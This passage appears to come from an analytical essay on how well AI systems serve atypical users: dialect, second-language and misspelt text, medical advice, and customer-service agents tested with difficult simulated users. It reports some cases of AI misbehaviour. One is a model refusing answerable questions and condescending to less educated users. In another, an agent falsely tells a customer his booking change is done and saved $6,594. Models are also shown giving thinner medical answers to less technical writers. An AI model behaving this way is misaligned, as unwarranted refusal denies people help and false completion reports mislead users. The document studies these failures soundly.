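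In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020; not the *Change is Hard* team) replied that real images are not like this example. They measured how far apart the categories are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, turning any training image into one from another category would mean changing at least one pixel value by 21% of the full brightness range. The usual attack can change any pixel value by at most 3%. The other three datasets also had a comfortable margin, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

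When images in different categories are separated by a minimum distance, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. It can assign each image to the category containing the nearest possible image, so changing an image by less than half that distance cannot alter the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods. Two robust training methods became both more accurate and more robust when combined with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

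The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes more data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that with a flexible enough classifier, adversarial training moves the boundary between two categories only slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the attack gets weaker. This supports the view that overly simple models cause much of the conflict. But their guarantee for finite data can require up to 1/ε^(3d) examples, where ε is the size of the attack and d is the number of values in each input. For ε = 0.1, that is a million examples with two values per input and 10³⁰ with ten,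 while a photograph has thousands of values.

In practice, adversarial training still usually lowers accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 points for a mild attack on CIFAR-10 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each time by 0.4 points. The gap has narrowed over the years.

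Recent methods further narrow the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that for training images close to the boundary between categories, weakening the attack hardly affected robustness and could improve accuracy. A method based partly on this finding balanced the two better than 14 other recent methods. Still, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as true of some distributions, which is all they proved. The 2020 reply seems right that the conflict is not a law for ordinary images, but nobody has yet found a training method that reliably avoids it.

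A bigger problem for atypical users is that robustness to adversarial attacks often doesn't carry over to other changes. *Generalist++* (2025) cites evidence that this robustness drops sharply even when the test uses a different mathematical limit on the attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), adversarial training made image models better at handling structural changes to a picture, but not changes in colour. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) also reports that adversarial training can widen differences in accuracy between groups of data, so it could make a model more robust to attacks but less fair to a rare group.

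### Questions written to fool a model

People can also write hard examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tests whether training on such examples makes models more robust. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either normally or while trying to fool a model that answered each question as they wrote. Those trying to fool the model earned a 15-cent bonus for each success, which could double their pay.

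The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the same passages. The table shows how often one model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions. Workers wrote the adversarial questions to try to fool another model, BERT. The middle column shows results from training on a random selection of these attempts, and the last column shows results from training only on questions that fooled BERT.

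| Test questions | Normal questions | Attempts to fool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TextbookQA | 35.6% | 29.8% | 25.4% |
| SearchQA | 24.9% | 17.0% | 15.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, which were also written to fool a model, but it hurt performance on most other tests. RoBERTa did better on 11 of the 12 datasets from outside the study when trained on normal questions than when trained on questions that had fooled a model. Random assignment kept the workers and passages otherwise comparable, so this is strong evidence.

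On the 11 datasets other than DROP, most of the loss from training on attempts to fool the model came from keeping only the successful ones. RoBERTa scored an average of 7.3 points lower when trained on successful attempts than when trained on normal questions, but only 2.6 points lower when trained on a random selection of attempts. Kaushik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to the random selection reduced its loss to 1.3 points.

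The bonus seems to have changed what people asked. In test sets of equal size, 148 of the normal questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts to fool BERT and 50 of the successful attempts. BERT was probably good at answering questions about dates, so workers had little reason to ask them. A training set of successful attempts would contain few of these questions, although many real users ask them.

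The models in this study are old, and a current model that answers nearly all such questions correctly might lose less. But the selection problem would remain, because whatever a model does well will always be rare among the examples it gets wrong.

Data from atypical users needn't have this problem. A person who stutters says both easy and hard sentences, in proportions set by what they want to say. Atypical users' data also differs from images with small adversarial changes. Those images stay very close to the originals, whereas a photograph without the object's label in view, or a sentence with long blocks, can be very far from anything in the training data. So the poor results with deliberately hard examples are not direct evidence against training on data from atypical users.

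The difference depends on how developers collect the data. If they ask disabled testers to break a system and keep only the recordings on which it failed, they select data in the same way as in the question-answering study. Those recordings are useful for finding faults, but for training it would probably be safer to keep all the recordings, including those the system recognised correctly, and mix them with plenty of ordinary speech.

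## Language models given non-standard English

Some users of language models are atypical because they make many typing errors, write in a dialect, or write in a second language. Researchers seldom have the same question from all of these people, so they usually take questions in standard English and use software to add errors or change the grammar. This is meant to keep the right answer the same in every version, but the software may produce text that few real people would write.

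### What changes for the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Appointment" might be one token, while "appiontment" breaks into several pieces that rarely occur together in the training data. The model then has to recover the word from those pieces and the rest of the sentence.

Dialects and second-language grammar usually leave words intact but combine them in rarer ways. For example, the words in "She always be studying" are all common, but the combination is rare in most training data.

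Unusual writing can also affect the answer even when the model interprets the question correctly. The model may infer from the spelling or grammar that the writer is poorly educated, and give a simpler or more guarded answer. It may also imitate the writing, because language models first learn by predicting how texts continue, and a text that begins in plain, disorganised English tends to stay that way.

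### The same questions in six dialects

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite three sets of questions in six dialects of English. They gave the questions to GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points across the three sets in Singaporean English, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points in African American English. Singaporean English was also the dialect that a separate language model predicted least well.

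The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, counts only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions cannot rise, so any rewording that makes a model change some answers will look harmful. By this measure, the small model Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points in Singaporean English on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But its accuracy over all the questions was 34.1% in both varieties, so it gained about as many right answers as it lost. GPT-4o-mini's results on the same test imply that about 8% of all questions went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 3 points, which is much smaller than the headline figure.

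A few grammatical features caused much of the drop in accuracy. Three of the worst were "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a shop on the corner"), a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect on questions where it applied. Of the 20 features that significantly lowered accuracy, nine occur in more than one dialect.

This gives some support to a narrow version of the prediction claim. A model that handles a missing "is" in one dialect will probably handle it in another, because the problem is the same, but that gives no reason to expect it to handle misspellings.

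Dialect text generated by software may understate the difficulty that language models have with dialect. Pan and colleagues cite research in which performance fell more on African American English written by people than on a version generated by software. That research used ReDial, a set of over 1,200 paired questions. According to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), ReDial exposed broad weaknesses in reasoning.

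*Lost in Simulation* (2026) studied real people working with an AI agent. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded at 49.2% of tasks with speakers of standard American English and 41.0% with speakers of African American English. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they told the agent, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

### One request at different levels of fluency

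Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at everyday requests instead of exam questions. They took requests for help with writing that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 versions. One request begins in these three ways:

| Version | Opening words |
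|---|---|
| Least fluent | "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" |
| More fluent | "Your foreign friend wants to introduce Chinese food to the class" |
| Most fluent | "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" |

All three go on to ask for a reply email of about 120 words that recommends a dish.

The researchers varied five features of the requests, each on a scale from 1 to 4: content (how relevant and detailed the request is), organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the resulting requests to 34 open models, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

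The models hardly ever copied misspellings or grammatical mistakes. But when a request had weaker content, organisation or vocabulary, the answer was weaker in the same way, at least for the three models on which Zhou and colleagues tested this. Such imitation isn't always bad, since someone who writes simple English may want an email that sounds like their own, but it doesn't serve people who use a model because their English is limited.

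Answer quality also fell. Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of four features, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the rest. For each level that a request dropped on one feature, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points lower, with the largest effects for content and mechanics. Each effect is smaller than the gain of about 0.21 points from a model ten times as large, but a less fluent writer is usually weaker on several features at once. Given the smallest and largest effects, the four must add up to between 0.26 and 0.46 points, so a writer one level lower on all four would lose more than the larger model gains.

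Some of that loss probably has little to do with English. A request with weak content leaves out details, which makes any assistant's answer less useful. The scoring model also saw a fluent translation of the original request rather than the version the other models received, so a model that faithfully followed a garbled request could lose marks. When people compared 100 translations with the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at 4.13 out of 5.

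Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, again using only three models. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, while those with better grammar got slightly worse ones. The scoring model's ratings correlated only 0.55 with people's, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. I trust the overall direction more than the ranking of the features.

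### Second-language English and typing errors together

A person writing in a second language can also make typing errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested the two separately and together. They rewrote questions in the style of beginners in English with eight first languages, and added typing errors at three rates. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the eight languages, with typing errors at the highest rate.

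| Model | Standard English | Second-language | Typing errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 42.2% |

To see whether the two problems interact, Liu and colleagues calculate:

overlap = loss from second-language English + loss from typing errors − loss from both together

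The overlap is zero if the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses, positive if it is smaller, and negative if it is larger. In the table, ChatGPT-5.2 loses 15.3 points from second-language English, 4.9 from typing errors and 19.7 from both, so the overlap is only 0.5 points. The paper's text gives about 11 points for this model, which does not match the paper's own scores.

Llama-3-8B has an overlap of almost 13 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once one kind of error has made a question hard, a second kind adds little difficulty. But Llama's score in standard English may be wrong. It is identical to Qwen's, and if it is correct, the mildest typing errors lower Llama's score by 10.5 points in standard English but by only about one point in second-language English.

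The losses from second-language English are surprisingly large for a strong model. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, lost only 2.8 points on MMLU in Singaporean English. Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level of proficiency to make the effect as visible as possible, and a question about law or medicine may lose necessary information when software rewrites it in a beginner's vocabulary. They do not report whether people could still answer the rewritten questions.

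On the other closed-ended tests, where each question has one right answer, second-language English again caused most of the drop in scores. It lowered the models' scores by 19 to 22 points on school mathematics problems and by 10 to 12 on a test of common sense. Scores usually fell most on questions in the style of Arabic or Spanish speakers and least on those in the style of French speakers.

The order of languages largely disappeared on open-ended tasks. The two kinds of error affected different models. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model lost from second-language English and then from typing errors at the highest rate. MT-Bench tests conversation, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaFarm compares a model's answers with reference answers.

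| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 11%, 5% | 18%, 33% | 7%, 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5%, 6% | 1%, 26% | 12%, 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8%, 14% | 11%, 23% | 12%, 12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8%, 13% | 10%, 33% | 14%, 17% |

These figures give a small test of whether performance on atypical users predicts robustness in general. On AlpacaFarm, the results fit that claim, since the models whose scores fell least with second-language English also fell least with typing errors. On MT-Bench, however, ChatGPT-5.2 lost the most from second-language English and the least from typing errors. On IFEval, DeepSeek lost almost nothing from second-language English but a quarter of its score from typing errors, so a developer who tested it only with second-language English would have missed the problem.

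Four models are far too few to settle the question. If an original score is wrong, as Llama's on MMLU may be, the two losses can also look more closely related than they are, just as they can when an in-distribution score is wrong.

The combined results on open-ended tasks were also mixed. On MT-Bench, combining the two kinds of error hurt ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the two stronger models, more than adding up the separate losses would have predicted. For Qwen, the two losses overlapped. The underestimate for the stronger models supports the detection claim, much like the speech recogniser that failed on Indian accents only when there was background noise.

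### When wording changes medical advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect medical advice. They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4, and recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral. A model's advice can also vary when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table gives the results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

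| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |
| All lower case | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Colourful language | +12.9 | +5.9 |

Typing errors changed the advice fairly often, but many of those changes did not involve wrongly telling patients to stay at home. Writing everything in lower case changed the advice slightly less often but produced more than twice as many of these dangerous errors. A developer who measured only how often answers changed would miss this difference.

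The models are old, and a small language model both rewrote the messages in a new tone and classified the answers. More colourful language may also give a different impression of the symptoms, and different advice could then be reasonable. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Sense and Sensitivity* by also giving the altered messages to doctors. Ten doctors and five models judged cases with changes in tone or in the patient's stated gender. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

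GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but never lost more than 3.6 points. For these models, accuracy on ordinary messages was a poor predictor of how much accuracy they lost on unusual ones.

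The researchers then kept only the cases where the change did not alter the doctors' majority view. On average, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. This selection partly accounts for the doctors' stability but not for the models' losses.

In this study, by contrast, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and changes in wording often made this worse. Unusual wording made the advice less reliable in both studies, but it didn't consistently lead to less care.

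### Misunderstood, or understood and treated differently

A language model can give a worse answer to someone whose writing is unusual because it misinterprets the question, or because it interprets the question correctly but answers differently anyway. Only misinterpretation resembles the failures of speech recognisers and image classifiers. Withholding an answer the model could have given is an alignment problem, and training the model to read misspelt text would not necessarily fix it.

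In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and left the question unchanged. All three models they tested were significantly less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described the user as having little education or as a non-native English speaker. Accuracy dropped most for users with both traits.

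Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 2024, refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% in either case. In some refusals, Claude wrote that the subject seemed to be outside the user's experience, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Condescending or mocking language appeared in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

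All three models are now obsolete. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their machine-written biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have much the same information about them.

Newer models show a milder form of the problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 low-risk health questions in several ways, in English and Chinese, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in vaguer, less technical language. The models answered essentially every question, and reviewers with medical training found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But answers to the less technical versions left out more relevant information and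 gave fewer practical next steps.

The difference was only about 0.12 points on a five-point scale for oversimplification, compared with a gap of 0.79 points between the best and worst models. Casual language alone made no difference to this score, so the models seem to have responded to signs of how much medicine the writer knew. Xu and colleagues then instructed the models to give everyone the same medical content while adapting the wording. Claude's answers improved by 0.18 points on average over all the versions, while DeepSeek's became slightly worse. Claude was evidently already able to give fuller answers, so this looks more like treating writers differently than misunderstanding them.

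The distinction is harder to draw in the other studies. Losses on multiple-choice questions in dialect probably come mostly from misunderstanding, since there is little reason for a model to choose a different option for a different writer. FABLE's lower scores could come from misunderstanding, imitation or missing details, and the medical results could also reflect assumptions about the patient. In a further test, Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. The quality of the advice differed between patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

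A developer could separate the two causes by asking the model to restate each request in standard English. If the restatement is wrong, the model has misunderstood the request. If it is right, the developer can send it to the model twice, once with a note about the writer's background and once without. Any consistent difference between the answers would be due to how the model treats that kind of person.

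### Training on non-standard text

Few experiments have trained language models on dialect or error-filled text and also tested them on standard benchmarks. None of those described here meets the conditions given at the start for a fair test of the training claim.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, come closest in their choice of text. They further trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, then trained them to follow instructions. The table gives scores before this training, after training on the dialect text, and after instruction training. GLUE is a set of language tasks in standard English, VALUE is a version of GLUE in African American English, and BBH tests reasoning.

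| Model | GLUE | VALUE | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 59.1 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 50.3 → 65.6 | 70.0 → 55.9 → 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 46.6 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 38.8 → 43.8 | 46.5 → 45.4 → 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.6 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 42.3 → 43.7 | 48.7 → 41.0 → 40.3 |

Training on the dialect text alone lowered all nine scores. After both training stages, Qwen did much better than before in African American English but worse in standard English, while Gemma did worse in both. These results give little support to the idea that training on unusual language helps everyone.

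This result isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because Painter and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of standard English. Further training on almost any small collection of text can make a model worse at following a benchmark's format. Qwen's reasoning score recovered to at least 73 after a final stage of training on preferred answers, which suggests that the dialect text had not destroyed its ability to reason. The paper also cites work on Québec French in which similar training narrowed the dialect gap with little loss on standard benchmarks.

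In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment with artificial errors. They trained four open models on about 123,000 examples, varying only the share of instructions in which software had misspelt, deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. After training on instructions that all contained errors, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on normal MMLU questions was 78.6%, compared with 78.1% after training on clean instructions. On questions with errors added, it was 72.8% instead of 71.4%. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of question.

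These gains are small, but they came without any loss on standard questions. Other results were more erratic. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% on normal BBH questions after training on error-free instructions, 66.0% with errors in a quarter of the instructions, 62.7% with errors in half, and 66.2% with errors in all of them. Nothing about the errors explains this pattern, so much of it is probably chance. The models were also tested on the same kinds of errors they were trained on, so even a large gain would not have shown that they were more robust in general.

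When developers train models on real users' writing, the quality of the answers seems to matter much more than the spelling of the questions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three small, older models with either typing errors in the inputs or wrong answers. On a question-answering test, Qwen2-0.5B scored 68.0 after clean training, 70.0 when a fifth of the training examples had typing errors, and 60.9 when a fifth had wrong answers. Developers therefore have little reason to discard badly spelt messages, provided that whoever writes the training answers has understood the questions.

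## AI agents tested with difficult simulated users

An AI agent that changes bookings or arranges refunds has to get the details it needs through conversation. A customer may answer half a question, lose patience or refuse to give a reason. How an agent copes with that can't be tested with single prompts in non-standard English. Having people hold thousands of these conversations is expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer.

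Most studies below use τ-bench, or its successor τ²-bench, in which the agent works for an airline or an online shop. The agent has rules, such as which tickets it may refund, and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. The simulated customer has a goal and some private facts, such as a user ID, and reveals them over several messages. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the correct outcome and whether the agent told the customer everything the task required. A tester can keep the task, tools and scoring the same and change only the customer's temperament.

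### One booking, two customers

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with Kimi K2 as the agent. A customer who is short of money wants to move all his business-class flights to economy and know how much he will save in total. With the usual simulated customer, the agent finds five business-class bookings, lists them and asks for confirmation. After the customer agrees, the agent works through the list and passes the test.

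In the second conversation, He and colleagues made the customer sceptical. The customer asks why he should bother giving details. When the agent offers to help him "upgrade" to economy, he complains that he said downgrade. He gives his user ID but balks at listing his reservations. The agent could have used the ID to look them up, as it did for the first customer. Instead, in the published transcript, it updates a single booking, with the cabin still set to "business", and tells him that the change is done and has saved him $6,594. The customer ends the conversation, and the agent fails.

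This is a serious fault because the customer leaves believing he has a refund. The fault did not appear in the conversation with the cooperative customer.

Other failures are harder to blame on the agent. In another of the paper's examples, a customer finds a family plan on her internet bill. One impatient version of her tells the agent to remove the plan, and it does. Another shouts that she never subscribed and demands to talk to a human, so the agent opens a support ticket and fails the test. This second version never asked the agent to remove the plan, and many companies would want their agent to open a ticket in that situation.

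### Steering a model towards impatience

Telling a model to be impatient works badly in long conversations. Human judges found that the requested trait had faded by the end of 94% of conversations with customers simulated this way. TraitBasis, a method developed by He and colleagues, changes the model's internal activity instead.

They start with four pairs of replies to the same messages. Both replies in a pair have the same purpose, but one is much more impatient. They run the replies through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and record its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, averaged over each reply. Then they calculate:

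impatience direction = average over the pairs of (activations for the impatient reply − activations for the calm reply)

Whatever the two replies share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. When the model later writes the customer's messages, they add this direction to its activations:

steered activations = ordinary activations + strength × impatience direction

Increasing the strength makes the customer more impatient, and adding two directions together can make a customer both impatient and sceptical. Judges found that the trait held steady or grew stronger in about 77% of these conversations.

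He and colleagues used the method to simulate sceptical, confused, impatient and incoherent customers. They tested four agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 35 new tasks in telecom and telehealth. The table shows what percentage of its original success rate each agent lost, averaged over airline, retail, and the two new domains together.

| Agent | Sceptical | Confused | Impatient | Incoherent |
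|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 3% | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 31% | 32% | 20% |

Results varied widely around the averages, and no trait was the hardest in every setting. GPT-5's success rate fell by 63% with impatient retail customers but only by about 12% with impatient customers in telecom and telehealth.

The losses also don't show which agent a company should choose. An agent that falls from 80% to 56% loses 30% of its success rate but still does better than one that falls from 50% to 48%. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025. He and colleagues work at Collinear AI, which stands to gain if developers decide they need tests like these. That is a reason to look carefully at how they made the difficult customers.

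The main worry is that a steered customer may not give the agent the information it needs. He et al. checked whether the traits were realistic, lasted and could be combined, and how well the traits' strength could be controlled. None of these checks shows that the customer still pursued the original goal. Strongly steering a small model's activations could plausibly make the simulated customer lose track of the task, and the agent would then fail because of the customer's error rather than its own.

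In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) test agents with difficult simulated customers who are meant to still give all the information the agent needs. These customers ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose their temper, or send messages that are very short or cut off halfway. A second model tracks which facts the customer has given and keeps the conversation going until the agent has them all. The researchers also rerun any conversation that fails a final check. Agents still did significantly worse with the difficult customers, so missing information is unlikely to explain all of the losses in the TraitBasis tests.

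A smaller study, *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), found that an agent passed the same task 50% of the time with one personality and 100% with another. This result adds little because this part of the study had only 19 simulated conversations, spread over five tasks and four personalities.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The result of a simulated stress test also depends on which simulated customer the testers treat as normal. *Lost in Simulation* tested this by keeping GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated customers, a nine-point difference could easily decide which agent looks better.

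The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The agent had failed all five attempts with simulated customers at the hardest level and passed all five at the easiest. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

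The close match comes partly from errors that cancel out. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On the tasks it had passed three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Chance may explain some of the first error, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second error, though each level had only three tasks.

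To measure how well simulated customers represented each group, the researchers averaged the absolute difference between real and simulated success across the levels of difficulty. Among people aged 18 to 34, this gap was 13.0 points for speakers of standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American English. With about 40 people in each group doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulation would show a gap of roughly 5 points by chance, so the order of the countries is uncertain.

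The contrast between the two American dialects is clearer when all ages are included, with gaps of 11.7 and 20.3 points. Much of this difference arises because the agent did worse with speakers of African American English. The simulated success rate was the same for every group, so the gap tends to grow as a group's real success falls. This doesn't explain why the gap was larger for Indians than for Kenyans, since the agent succeeded slightly more often with Indians.

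Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a stronger agent, GPT-5.2, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

People were less polite than the models and wrote much shorter messages. 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. They also tended to give fewer details at once, whereas a simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

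Four models trained specially to imitate people had the opposite effect, with agent success rates below 63.6%. But Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their assigned role rather than to realism. A simulated customer that makes an agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

### What difficult customers reveal

The fall from 77.8% with the easiest simulated customer to 63.6% with people is a relative loss of 18%, which is within the range of average losses in the TraitBasis tests, from about 7% for GLM-4.5 to 27% for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the trouble agents seem to have with difficult customers may also arise with ordinary people, who write short messages and leave things out too.

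The tests show convincingly that difficult simulated customers expose faults that cooperative simulated ones miss, but they don't compare difficult customers with typical people, which limits their support for the detection claim. If a dozen ordinary customers would have provoked the same false report of a refund, the company needed more realistic tests but not necessarily more unusual testers.

*Lost in Simulation* compared speakers of two American dialects, using real people rather than simulated users and keeping the agent, tasks and scoring the same. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was almost 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only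 22 speakers of African American English.

The agent also took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an order for the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American English and 25.2% with speakers of standard American English. A company that tested only with the second group would have found this fault but underestimated how often it happens. The result is therefore better evidence that testing with atypical users shows how serious a fault is than that it reveals new faults.

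Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong things. The researchers examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with real customers. In most of the failures with real customers, they blamed the customer, who had misunderstood something, been ambiguous or followed only part of the instructions. Newell would probably have called many of these design faults, since real customers will always misunderstand things and a good agent should notice.

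A fall in the automatic score may not mean an equal fall in how well the agent serves people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people playing the customer judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They also judged that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as passes. Their judgement isn't always better than the automatic check, because they were playing a role and may have overlooked errors in the database, as the sceptical airline customer did.

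### Training agents with more lifelike customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tests the training claim more directly than most studies. It describes a program that generates personalities for simulated customers. A language model rewrites the program over many rounds, keeping versions whose customers behave like the people in recorded conversations and cover the same range of behaviour. The comparison uses 19 features, such as message length, politeness and how often the customer objects.

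One simulated customer created by the program is typing with one hand on a crowded train and gives one detail at a time. Human judges thought the program's customers were real people 80% of the time, the same rate as for actual people, compared with 47% for the standard simulated customers.

The researchers then trained two copies of an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on successful conversations. One copy was trained only on conversations with standard customers, and the other on a mixture of standard and lifelike ones. Both had the same amount of data and training. The table shows how often each copy succeeded with standard customers and with versions of the four difficult customers from He and colleagues.

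| Tasks and training | Standard | Sceptical | Incoherent | Impatient | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, standard only | 67.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Retail, mixture | 75.0% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Airline, standard only | 65.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Airline, mixture | 65.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The mixture did no harm with standard customers, and in retail it may have helped. But the retail gain of 7.5 points is only three tasks out of 40. There was no gain in airline or in a third experiment that trained on both domains together, where both copies succeeded with 65.0% of standard customers. These results are encouraging for developers who want to serve difficult customers, since the mixture seems to do little or no harm with standard ones, but they are weak evidence that everyone benefits.

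The test also can't show whether the training helps with traits that were absent from it. The program that generated the training customers started from a list that included scepticism and frustration, and later versions added typing errors and ignored questions, although the paper calls the four difficult customers out-of-distribution. Nearly all of the retail gain with difficult customers came from the confused ones, who keep second-guessing themselves, and the paper notes that this behaviour was common in the training mixture. A stricter test would remove every confused customer from the training data and check whether the agent still improved with them.

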